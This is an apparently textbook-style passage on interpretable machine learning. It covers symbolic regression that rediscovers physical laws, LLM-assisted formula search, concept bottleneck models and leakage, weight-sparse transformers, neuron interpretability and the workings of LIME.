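PySR's output is a list of the most accurate formula it found at each size. Suppose we give it the orbits of the six planets known to Kepler and allow only arithmetic and square roots. If *a* is a planet's distance from the Sun, in multiples of the Earth's distance, the best formulas for its year are:

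| Size | Formula for the planet's year | Typical error (Earth years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 10.6 |
| 3 | 2.84*a* | 2.1 |
| 4 | *a*√*a* | less than 0.01 |

The last formula is Kepler's third law. Longer formulas could only reduce an error that is already tiny, so a scientist would probably stop here. PySR can also score each formula by how much accuracy it gains for its extra length. The list may not contain the best formulas, because the search is random and covers only a small part of an enormous space of possible formulas.

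### Rediscovering gravity

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) tested whether PySR could find Newton's law of gravitation without being told the masses of the bodies. They used the positions and velocities of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals from 1980 to 2013. They trained on the first 30 years and tested on the last three. The data came from NASA's Horizons service, which calculates orbits with a gravitational model fitted to observations, so they are much cleaner than raw telescope readings and already follow the law that PySR was supposed to find.

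Lemos and colleagues first trained a neural network, because searching for a formula and 31 masses at the same time would have taken far too long. For each of the 465 pairs of bodies, the network calculated a force from their relative position and estimated masses. The computer added up the forces on each body, divided the total by the body's estimated mass, and compared the result with its actual acceleration. Training adjusted the network and the 31 mass estimates together. PySR then searched for a formula that reproduced the network's forces in 500 examples.

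Lemos and colleagues built much of Newton's physics into the model beforehand. The model divides the force on a body by the body's number to get its acceleration, which is Newton's second law and makes that number a mass. They also imposed the third law, that two bodies pull on each other equally and in opposite directions. They made the forces depend only on relative positions, and rotated the data at random so that no direction in space was special. They set the Sun's mass to 1, gave the network distances on a logarithmic scale, and gave PySR the distance between the bodies as an input. They still had to find how the force depends on the two masses and the distance.

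PySR tested over 100 million formulas. The highest-scoring one was Newton's law of gravitation, in which force is proportional to the product of the masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance.

The masses learned with the network were off by 9.1% on average. Lemos and colleagues then replaced the network with the formula and fitted the masses again, which reduced the average error to 1.6%. The network's predicted orbits drifted from the true ones after several months, but over the three test years the formula with the new masses did as well as Newton's law with the correct masses.

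The largest errors were for bodies that hardly affect the others, such as Mercury, Venus and some small moons. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration under gravity, so it can be inferred from the data only through the body's pull on its neighbours. Venus has no moon and pulls only weakly on the other planets, so its mass is almost impossible to determine from these data, even with the correct equation.

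### Formulas proposed by language models

PySR mutates formulas at random, but a language model trained on a great deal of scientific text can suggest formulas that suit the problem. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of using one. In LLM-SR, the model receives a description of the problem and writes a formula as a short computer program with its constants left blank. An ordinary fitting method fills in the constants and measures the error, and the best formulas go into the next request to the model. LaSR combines a language model with PySR. The model describes in words what the successful formulas have in common, and those descriptions guide later changes to the formulas.

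In newer systems, the model works as an agent that analyses the data itself. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) reports that removing the data-analysis tool from one such system, SR-Scientist, cut the share of problems it fitted to within 1% from 63.6% to 35.7% with one language model. The drop was smaller with two others.

It is hard to tell whether a language model has found a formula in the data or reproduced it from its training text. The usual test problems are a hundred or so equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, which are probably in any large model's training text. *LLM-ACES* (2026) prompted a model for new candidates 100 times, each time giving it the best formula so far and its error. The model recovered 31 of 120 Feynman equations exactly, which the paper takes as a sign of memorization.

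Shojaee and colleagues therefore built 239 problems whose answers a model can't simply recite. For 111 of them, they rearranged Feynman's equations to solve for a different variable, as one might turn a formula for the force between two masses into one for the distance between them, and kept only those that a language model couldn't answer without data. The other 128 add an invented but plausible term to a known equation in chemistry, biology, physics or materials science.

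The best method found the right form for 31.5% of the rearranged equations. On the problems with invented terms, the best results ranged from 9.9% in physics to 28.1% in materials science. Models given only the problem description, without data, found the right form for at most 7.2% of the rearranged equations and almost none of the others, so the data mattered. The language models in this test were small, and all are now old. *A-SR* (2026) points out that a rearranged equation can still contain familiar patterns, so the rearranged problems may not completely rule out memorization.

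In September 2026, Huang, Liu and colleagues tested more recent models on a harder benchmark in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* They took published formulas for 118 research problems, changed the structure of each one, and hid the new version in a simulator. The models started with no data and had to choose their own experiments. GPT-6 did best of the 14 models, recovering the complete hidden law in 42% of the problems. Memory doesn't explain its success, because it scored nearly as high, 39%, on the 46 problems where no model could recite even the published formula. The average across all the models was 12% to 13%. In one problem, based on the Beer–Lambert law of how substances absorb light, all 14 models found the familiar part of the formula but missed the new part.

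### Why a formula that fits may not be the law

On the materials science problems of Shojaee and colleagues, 88% of the formulas that one version of LLM-SR found stayed within 10% of the correct value at every test point, but only 20% had the right form.

Many formulas look alike over a limited range. Huang and colleagues gave a model 37 measurements of a ratio that describes how electric charge is spread inside the proton. The model fitted six kinds of formula, all with about the same error, 0.012. The measurements went up to 1.83 on the energy scale. At 5.85, the formulas' predictions ranged from 0.09 to 1.02.

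Huang and colleagues also had the models fit formulas to real data and checked whether the formulas respected known scientific constraints. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in accuracy, the more accurate one was also more scientifically valid only 54% of the time, counting ties in validity as half. On a problem about gold atoms capturing neutrons, the best-fitting formula included a resonance (a sharp peak in the capture rate) that doesn't exist.

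A second reason is that the system may never reach the states where two laws differ. Brunton and colleagues applied SINDy to a three-variable description of a simulated fluid flowing past a cylinder. Once the flow settles into a regular rhythm, the third variable, *z*, equals *x*² + *y*². The terms *xz* and *x*(*x*² + *y*²) are then identical, so the data can't show which belongs in the equation. SINDy returned incorrect cubic terms when given only the settled flow, and the correct quadratic terms when the data included the period before the flow settled.

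Pan and Bölcskei give a simpler example. In both of these systems, the first equation is d*x*/d*t* = *x*:

- d*y*/d*t* = *x* + *y*
- d*y*/d*t* = 5*x* + *y*

If *x* starts at zero, it stays there, and *y* grows identically in both systems. Even perfect measurements of such a run would not show whether the coefficient is 1 or 5. This resembles the earlier problem of parameters that data can't separate, but here the form of the equation may be unknown too. A single wave that travels at a constant speed without changing shape can satisfy both the Korteweg–De Vries equation for shallow water and a much simpler equation in which every wave moves at that speed. Measuring a taller wave would distinguish the two, because it would travel faster under the first equation but not the second.

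For linear equations, Pan and Bölcskei prove exactly which starting points are enough. A system with *n* variables needs runs from *n* starting points, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. With fewer, there are always at least two different equations that produce the same runs. They also prove that

*c* × (difference in coefficients) ≤ (difference in solutions) ≤ *C* × (difference in coefficients)

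where the difference in solutions is the largest gap between the two systems' closest-matching runs, over all starting points in a region around zero. The constants *c* and *C* depend on the size of that region, the length of the runs and a limit on the coefficients. The left-hand inequality is the useful one here, because it means that two linear equations with nearly the same solutions must have nearly the same coefficients. But the guarantee can be loose. If the region has a radius of 1, the matrix of coefficients has a norm of at most 1 and the runs last at least half a unit of time, *c* is about 0.034. Solutions that agree to within 0.01 then guarantee only that the coefficients agree to within about 0.3.

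For nonlinear equations the guarantee is weaker. When the solutions differ only slightly, they have to agree four times as closely to halve the possible error in the equation. The guarantee also covers only the region where the runs start. Pan and Bölcskei draw two functions that are equal near zero but differ further out, and we can't tell them apart from runs that start near zero.

Even an equation of the right form may have constants with no clear meaning. If *x* is how much warmer a room is than the air outside, the 0.5 in d*x*/d*t* = −0.5*x* is 1/(*RC*). If *x* is the amount of a drug in the blood, the same 0.5 is the rate at which the body removes it. The computer cannot distinguish these cases. The numbers that Lemos and colleagues found were masses because the researchers had put Newton's second law into the model before training it.

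When an equation has the wrong form, its constants also depend on the range of the data, as the estimated efficiency of the machine with friction did. In one of Huang and colleagues' simulations, the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere followed an exponential curve from 1958 to 2026. GPT-5.5 fitted an exponential, but then submitted 369.4 + 1.88*t* + 0.0137*t*², where *t* is the number of years since 2000. This quadratic matches the data closely, but fitting it to different years would give different coefficients.

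## Can a neural network be built from named concepts?

Equations suit data whose variables already mean something, such as a temperature or a distance. An X-ray is a grid of pixels, and nobody could make sense of a formula with thousands of pixels as its variables. In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network first scores the image for concepts that people have chosen and named, such as "bone spurs". A second, smaller model then computes the answer from those scores alone.

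### Predicting the concepts first

Researchers had tried this on faces and animals by 2009, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived the idea with modern networks. One task was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays from 0 to 3. Radiologists had also recorded ten findings for each X-ray, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

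If *g* is the network that turns an image *x* into concept scores, and *f* is the model that turns the scores into an answer, the loss for each image is

error of *f*(*g*(*x*)) + *λ* × (total error of the concept scores *g*(*x*))

The number *λ* sets how much the concepts matter compared with the answer. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training:

- Joint training adjusts *f* and *g* together to minimise this loss.
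- Sequential training fits *g* to the concepts alone, then fits *f* to the scores that *g* produces.
- Independent training also fits *g* to the concepts alone, but it fits *f* to the radiologists' own findings. The two parts work together only once the model is in use.

On the X-rays, using concepts did not reduce accuracy. The typical error was 0.418 with joint or sequential training, 0.435 with independent training and 0.441 for an ordinary network. The second task was to identify 200 species of bird from photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. The joint model was wrong 19.9% of the time and the sequential and independent models about 24%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

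The main attraction is that a person can correct a concept's score. In an invented example, *g* scores narrowing and bone spurs at 2 each, and *f* averages the two scores to predict a grade of 2. If a radiologist notices that the "spur" is only a flaw in the image and changes its score to 0, the grade falls to 1.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's scores with the radiologists' findings. Correcting two of the ten scores reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model with *λ* at only 0.01, corrections made the predictions slightly worse, because the model's scores did not match the concepts well.

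The concepts also gave some protection against misleading backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each species of bird onto its own type of scenery for training and swapped the scenery for the test. An ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, and the joint model misclassified 48.2%. An attribute such as a black wing occurs in many species, so it appeared against many backgrounds during training.

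Even so, a concept bottleneck model is only partly readable. In the bird model, *f* is a simple weighted sum, but in the X-ray model it is a small neural network. In both models, *g* is a large network. A radiologist can check whether a score for bone spurs is right but can't follow how the network computed it.

### When a score means more than its label

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues retrained the X-ray model with one finding at a time. For one finding, predicting the grade from the radiologists' values gave an error of 0.80. The joint model's score for the same finding gave an error of 0.44, almost as low as the model's 0.42 with all ten findings. The score must therefore contain information about the grade that the finding itself doesn't.

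Researchers call this leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define it using mutual information, written *I*, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A concept leaks information about the task if

*I*(predicted score; answer) > *I*(true concept; answer)

A score can also leak information about other concepts. A unit labelled "wing colour" might then reflect the shape of the beak as well.

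Joint training encourages leakage because any extra information in the scores helps *f* reduce its error. But leakage can also happen when *g* is trained without the answers. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to score handwritten digits for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then trained a second network to predict from those two scores whether a digit was odd or even. The data contained no 4s or 5s, so the true value of both concepts was always "no" and should have been no help in predicting the answer. The second network was still right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

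This was possible because the scores were probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers. A 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so it may get a somewhat higher "is a 4" score, even though the right answer for both is "no". The second network can use these differences to identify the digit.

Leakage makes it risky to correct a concept's score. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts. During training, the model may learn to encode information about the spread in the score for the grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change that information too.

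### What it costs to stop the leak

The simplest fix is to round every score to yes or no before *f* uses it. This removes most of the extra information, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture a surprising amount about simple images.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a penalty to the loss instead. Each unit has a target of +3 if its concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and the penalty grows with the squared distance from the target. Two images with the same concept should then produce nearly the same value, so the value can carry little other information about the image.

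To test the penalty, they withheld some attributes from the models and measured how much more the units revealed about those attributes than the true concepts do. In the table, 0% means no leakage and 100% means the units revealed the withheld attributes completely.

| Task | Leakage, ordinary bottleneck | Accuracy | Leakage, strongest penalty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes in computer-drawn scenes | 18.1% | 100% | 0.0% | 30.1% |
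| Objects in small photographs | 18.5% | 73.8% | 17.6% | 70.5% |
| Bird species | 3.8% | 77.6% | 2.4% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 91.1% | 0.7% | 88.7% |

In the drawn scenes, the penalty stopped the leakage and showed that the model had depended on it almost entirely. On real photographs, the penalty removed only part of the measured leakage and lowered accuracy by two to four points. Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lower accuracy isn't a fault, since it shows that the model relies less on hidden information.

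Low leakage figures can be misleading. With the weakest penalty, leakage in the drawn scenes was only 2.5%, yet accuracy was 100%. The measure covered only the withheld attributes, so the units may have encoded the shape directly. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found almost no leakage in one design, but only because that design bypasses its concepts and predicts the answer from the image.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. People can rarely list every concept a task requires, and when the list is incomplete, a strict bottleneck has to be inaccurate. With only 22 of the bird attributes, a model without leakage identified 47.6% of the birds correctly, while a version with 500 extra, unnamed units identified 73.3%.

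The extra units could easily have made the named ones irrelevant. To prevent this, Espinosa Zarlenga added a second term to the loss, which measures the error in the answer after someone sets every named concept to its true value. The model then responded well to corrections. On average, 4.3 of the five concepts with the largest weights for each species were also in the top five in the model without leakage. Without the extra term, the average was 2.0.

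This is good evidence that the model uses its named concepts sensibly, but the additional 26 percentage points of accuracy must come from information that the concepts don't capture. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this and considers a partial explanation of each prediction useful. That seems reasonable for identifying birds, but less reassuring in the biopsy example, where information outside the named concepts could determine the treatment.

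Another of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments suggests that responding to corrections is a weak test of readability. Adding the extra loss term alone made an ordinary network correctable, although nothing in its training required the units to predict their concepts. The units still predicted them fairly well, with an average AUC of 0.81, compared with about 0.94 for the bottleneck models.

### Finding the concepts after training

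A strict bottleneck is especially hard to use in a language model, which predicts the next word of a text. The text can be about anything, so no list of concepts would be complete, and the designer would have to accept either leakage or much worse predictions.

Researchers therefore often look for concepts inside a finished language model using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the first one's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large collection. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, which people can name afterwards. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that this approach tries to locate each concept within a model, but the model may contain other things too.

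Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, build a sparse autoencoder into the model itself, for data in tables. Their method, XNNTab, has four training steps:

1. Train an ordinary neural network.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder to reproduce the activity of its last hidden layer from a small number of features.
3. Retrain the network's final layer to make predictions from the reproduced activity.
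4. Merge the autoencoder's output layer with the network's final layer. Both only compute weighted sums, so together they form a single weighted sum of the features.

A separate program then takes the training cases that activate each feature most and searches for a short rule that describes them. In a model of people's incomes, the rule for one feature was "unmarried, aged 22 or under, and working at most 32 hours a week".

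Elhadri and colleagues tested XNNTab on seven data sets. The table shows the four for which they also report its plain accuracy. Their main measure, the F1 score, gives every class equal weight and runs from 0 to 1. XGBoost is a popular black-box method that combines many decision trees.

| Task | F1: better of logistic regression and decision tree | F1: XNNTab | F1: XGBoost | Accuracy: XNNTab | Active features per prediction |
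|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.787 | 0.795 | 0.815 | 85.0% | 29 |
| Bank customers who leave | 0.735 | 0.752 | 0.750 | 86.1% | 33 |
| Type of forest | 0.844 | 0.878 | 0.942 | 96.8% | 115 |
| Phases of a gesture | 0.448 | 0.634 | 0.638 | 66.5% | 32 |

XNNTab was more accurate than the two simple models on six of the seven data sets and about as accurate on the seventh. But Elhadri and colleagues didn't compare it with an explainable boosting machine, which would have been a harder test than a single tree.

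Elhadri and colleagues call XNNTab fully interpretable, which is an overstatement. The model computes its predictions from the features, and the rules only approximately describe those features. The rule about young, unmarried part-time workers covers just 38% of the cases that strongly activate its feature. They acknowledge that the rules are post-hoc and that some features have no rule. A reader would also have to consider about 115 features to understand one prediction on the forest data, compared with only three or four for a spam-detection model.

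### Language models with most connections removed

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, without choosing any concepts in advance. During training, they set nearly all the weights to zero. A zero weight is a missing connection, so each neuron interacts with only a few others and a person has fewer paths to trace.

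After every training step, the computer keeps the largest weights in each part of the network and sets the rest to zero. It keeps fewer as training goes on, until only about one weight in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models. Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code, then gave them 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it, testing circuits by freezing every neuron outside them at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

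One task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has nine connections. Near the start of the network, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Much later in the network, an attention head, which copies information from earlier in the text, uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and the second's to choose the matching closing mark.

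Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict mistakes, which is better evidence that they understood it. The model's task was to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list was inside another. The circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two opening brackets among ten symbols give an average of 0.2, but two among 100 give only 0.02. They therefore predicted that the model would close a long inner list with one bracket instead of two, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

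Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the leading models. It also took a researcher about a day to understand each of three circuits, which the team had chosen because they looked simple. As a possible way around this demand for computing power, the team trained small sparse models to imitate ordinary ones layer by layer. Changing the "type of quotation mark" signal in the sparse model then changed the ordinary model's choice too, but these results are preliminary.

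Most of a sparse model also remains unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single weights and had a language model write a short rule for when each one mattered. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of its effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. On new text, the rules passed reliably for 15% of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 0.4% in an ordinary model. Those two models differ in other ways too. In a fairer comparison, between two models with the same design, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the ordinary one.

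### Are ordinary neurons already readable?

These redesigns assume that ordinary networks are hard to read. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores several unrelated concepts in each neuron. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) accept this explanation in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures* and conclude that only a different kind of architecture can solve the problem.

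In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its own evidence. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of that evidence. A famous neuron in an early image network responded to both cats and cars, which looked like a clear case of superposition. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share.

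Almost none of the neurons in that network's last layer had made sense. Cammarata trained a version with the same size and data but more modern design features, and 99% to 100% of its last-layer neurons made sense. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs, counting positive and negative activity separately. Some neurons that seem to mix jobs make sense once one knows their history. One first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

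Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% depends on what counts as a single job and how much weak activity is included. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. This resembles leakage, because the label describes the strong responses but the network may also use the weak ones.

In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), the team kept only the most active 7.8% of the neurons in one model's selected components at each word, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. This suggests that weak activity matters little, at least on average.

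inneratom-ai then tested 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. So even if every neuron in a large model had a clear label, a person would have far more of them to follow for each word.

Other researchers also have doubts. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that we understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's figure doesn't necessarily contradict Cammarata's, because researchers can know what most neurons respond to without knowing how they combine to produce an answer. In Lipton's terms, such a network would be closer to decomposable but still far from simulatable.

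If Cammarata is right, researchers could study the neurons of an ordinary network, so using 100 times the computing power on a sparse model would be harder to justify. The case for concept bottlenecks would weaken less, because a hospital may want a model that works with the findings its radiologists already record, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that a network has a neuron for each one.

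## How does LIME explain a single prediction?

LIME only requires being able to run a model, whereas someone has to design or look inside each of the readable models described so far.

### The algorithm

The algorithm of Ribeiro and colleagues has six steps:

1. Divide the input into pieces that a person can recognise. In a text, these are the different words. In an image, they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, known as superpixels. A row of ones, with one for each piece, stands for the complete input.
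2. Choose at random how many pieces to keep, and then which ones. Change the ones for the other pieces to zeros.
3. Turn the row into an altered copy of the input, by deleting the missing words or painting the missing patches grey, and record the model's output.
4. Give the altered copy a weight that is larger the closer it is to the original.
5. After several thousand copies, choose the *K* pieces that best predict the model's output.
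6. Fit a weight for each of those pieces. These weights are the explanation.

The random number in step 2 matters for long texts. If every word in a 100-word text had a 50% chance of staying, nearly all the copies would keep between 35 and 65 words, and none would be close to the original.

LIME's explanation doesn't need to use the same features as the model. A classifier may turn each word into hundreds of numbers that mean nothing to a person, but LIME still describes the classifier's behaviour in terms of the words themselves.

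In symbols, the explanation of an input *x* is the *g* in *G* that minimises

*L*(*f*, *g*, *π*ₓ) + *Ω*(*g*)

Here *f* is the model, and its output is usually the probability of one class. *G* is the set of candidate explanations, in this case all weighted sums of the pieces. *Ω* measures complexity. It is zero for a sum with at most *K* non-zero weights and infinite for any longer one, so it acts as a strict limit on length. *L* measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near *x*:

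*L* = sum over all copies of *π*ₓ(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*′))²

Each copy appears here in two forms. The model receives *z*, the altered text or image, and the explanation receives *z*′, the row of ones and zeros. The factor *π*ₓ(*z*) is the copy's weight, which comes from an exponential kernel:

*π*ₓ(*z*) = *e*^(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/*σ*²)

*D* is the distance between the copy and the original, and *σ* is the kernel width. The original has a weight of 1, a copy at distance *σ* has 0.37, and a copy at twice that distance has 0.02. A small *σ* makes the explanation very local, while a very large one gives all the copies about the same weight.

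There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten words out of 100, so step 5 uses a shortcut called the Lasso, a regression with a penalty on the total size of the weights. When the penalty is high enough, every weight is zero. As the computer lowers the penalty, pieces enter the sum one after another, and the computer stops when there are *K*. The penalty also shrinks the weights of the selected pieces, so step 6 fits those weights again without the penalty.

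LIME's running time depends on how fast the model is and how many copies it processes, but not on the size of the training data. With 5,000 copies, explaining one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of the image network Inception took about ten minutes.

Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* uses a spam filter for YouTube comments as an example. The filter gives "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)" a 99% probability of being spam. In the chapter's listed copies of the comment with words deleted, the probability stays at 99% whenever "channel!" is present and drops to 17% whenever it is missing, so LIME gives all the weight to "channel!". For the harmless comment "PSY is a good guy", every weight is zero because no deletion changes the prediction. The filter may have let this comment through because it contained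 no suspicious words, but LIME can't show this because its explanations of text include only words that are present.

When a model chooses among several classes, LIME explains each class separately. Ribeiro and colleagues gave Inception a picture of a dog with an acoustic guitar. Its top three predictions were an electric guitar (32%), an acoustic guitar (24%) and a Labrador (21%). For the electric guitar, LIME highlighted the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable.

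Ribeiro and colleagues mention two limits. First, the pieces may be unable to express what the model does. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", for example, no particular patch is responsible. Second, the model may be too irregular near the input for any weighted sum to imitate. LIME can at least measure the second problem by reporting how well the sum fits the altered copies.

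### An example small enough to work by hand

Suppose a model estimates the probability that a review is positive, and the review is "not bad". Keeping or removing each word gives only four possible copies, so we can use them all instead of drawing a random sample.

| Text | Model's output | Fit with equal weights | Fit with weights of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not bad" | 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
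| "not" | 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| "bad" | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| (empty) | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.03 |

With equal weights, the best sum is 0.325 + 0.35 × "not" − 0.05 × "bad", where each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. If copies with more words missing count less, as in the last column, the best sum is 0.03 + 0.56 × "not" + 0.16 × "bad". The coefficient of "bad" changes from slightly negative to clearly positive, even though the model is the same.

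This happens because the effect of "bad" depends on the other word. Adding "bad" to "not" raises the output by 0.3, while adding it to an empty text lowers the output by 0.4. When all the texts are weighted equally, the fit averages these two effects and gives "bad" a weight of −0.05. The other fit gives the empty text almost no weight, so it depends more on the texts closest to the full review. With an extremely narrow kernel, each word's weight would be the drop in output when that word alone is removed, which is 0.7 for "not" and 0.3 for "bad".

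If distance is the share of words removed, the weight on "bad" is positive for kernel widths below about 1.4 and negative above that. Both signs are correct because "bad" pushes the model toward a positive verdict in this review, but slightly away from one on average across all four texts. Someone who sees only "bad: −0.05" or "bad: +0.16" can't tell whether the weight describes this review or the average.

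The equal-weights fit accounts for 51% of the variation in the model's output, and the other for 80% by its own weighting. A sum with one more term would match all four outputs exactly:

0.5 − 0.4 × "bad" + 0.7 × ("not" and "bad" together)

This version shows how the model actually treats the phrase, but LIME's standard sums have no terms for combinations.

The difficulty disappears if the model is a weighted sum. Many simple text classifiers multiply each word's coefficient by its TF-IDF, a count of the word that is scaled down if the word is common in other texts, and add up the products. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) proves that LIME's weight for a word is then close to 1.36 times that word's product, if each word is a small part of the text. The factor is the same for all words, so LIME ranks them correctly.

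### How the software treats tables

With tabular data, it is less obvious what removing a piece means, because every patient has an age. By default, the released LIME software divides each numerical column of the training data into quartiles, four ranges with equal numbers of cases. A piece counts as present if its value is in the same quartile as the original value, and absent otherwise.

According to *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), LIME makes each altered copy by picking a random quartile for every column and drawing a value from within it. The model receives these values, but the explanation uses only ones and zeros that record whether each value is in the same quartile as the original value.

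The weights therefore mean something different from regression slopes. Suppose a model's predicted risk rises by 0.2 percentage points with each year of age, and the ages in the training data are spread evenly from 0 to 100. With equal weighting, LIME compares the average prediction in a patient's quartile with the average in the other three. The age weight is +10 points for an 80-year-old, +3.3 for a 60-year-old and −3.3 for a 30-year-old. The slope is the same for all three, and the 30-year-old's weight is negative only because the average predicted risk is lower between ages 25 and 50 than across the other ages. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that for a linear model, each average weight is proportional to that variable's slope. But the constant of proportionality depends on the quartile and the kernel width, and it can be negative, as it is for the 30-year-old.

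*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) shows that, given enough copies, the input affects the explanation only through the range each of its values falls into. Two patients in the same quartile on every variable should therefore get the same explanation, apart from random variation, even if the model gives them very different risks.

The copies also come from all over the data rather than from around the patient. As *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) points out, they form more of a global neighbourhood than a local one, and the software relies on the kernel to compensate. But the default kernel is wide, at 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, so the explanation is not very local. In the form of the kernel that Garreau and von Luxburg use, a copy in which every value has moved to another quartile still has a weight of 0.41, compared with 1 for a copy in which none has.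 The software has an option to draw numerical values from around the original instead.

The software also departs from the 2016 algorithm by using the Lasso only if the user asks for it. Otherwise, for explanations of up to six pieces, it adds pieces one at a time. For longer ones, it fits all the pieces together and keeps those with the largest effects. It then fits the final weights by ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights and so shrinks them slightly. Two studies that report using "LIME" may therefore have used noticeably different methods.

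### A few explanations to represent the whole model

Each LIME explanation covers a single prediction, and users rarely have time to read thousands. Ribeiro and colleagues' submodular pick chooses a small set of explanations that together show as much of the model's behaviour as possible.

It starts by explaining many inputs and putting the results in a table *W*, with a row for each input and a column for each word. The entry *W*ᵢⱼ is the size of word *j*'s weight in explanation *i*, ignoring its sign. The overall importance of a word is

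*I*ⱼ = √(*W*₁ⱼ + *W*₂ⱼ + …)

A word gets a high importance score if it matters in many explanations. The coverage of a set of explanations is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one of them, so a word that appears in five explanations counts once. The goal is to find the set of *B* explanations with the highest coverage, where *B* is the number the user is willing to read.

Finding the best set of explanations is NP-hard, so the algorithm is greedy. It starts with the explanation that has the highest coverage, then repeatedly adds the one that increases coverage the most. In an invented example, "Host" and "Posting" have an importance of 3 each, and "God" and "Re" have 2 each. Explanation A contains "God" and "Host", B contains "Posting" and "Re", and C contains "Host" and "Posting". With *B* = 2, the algorithm starts with C, which covers 6, and then adds A or B to reach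 8. The best choice is A and B, which together cover 10.

The greedy algorithm always achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the coverage of the best set of *B* explanations. Coverage is submodular, which means that an explanation adds less when the user has already seen more. At each step, adding the entire best set would close the gap between the current coverage and the best possible, so at least one of its *B* members would close at least 1/*B* of the gap. The algorithm's choice does at least as well. After *B* steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/*B*)^*B* of the best coverage, which is always below 1/*e*, or about 37%.

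The guarantee applies to coverage, which isn't quite the same as understanding. The table ignores signs, so a word that counts for a class in some texts and against it in others is fully covered after it appears once. A pattern that affects only a few inputs also gets low importance, however harmful it is. In a hospital, a misleading pattern in the predictions for a rare group of patients would be easy to miss.

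By default, the software explains 1,000 inputs and picks five of the explanations. With 5,000 copies of each input, this takes about five million runs of the model. This method is also hard to apply to images, because a patch in one photograph has no counterpart in another. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest comparing patches by features such as colour, but left this for later work.

### Kernel SHAP: the same regression with different weights

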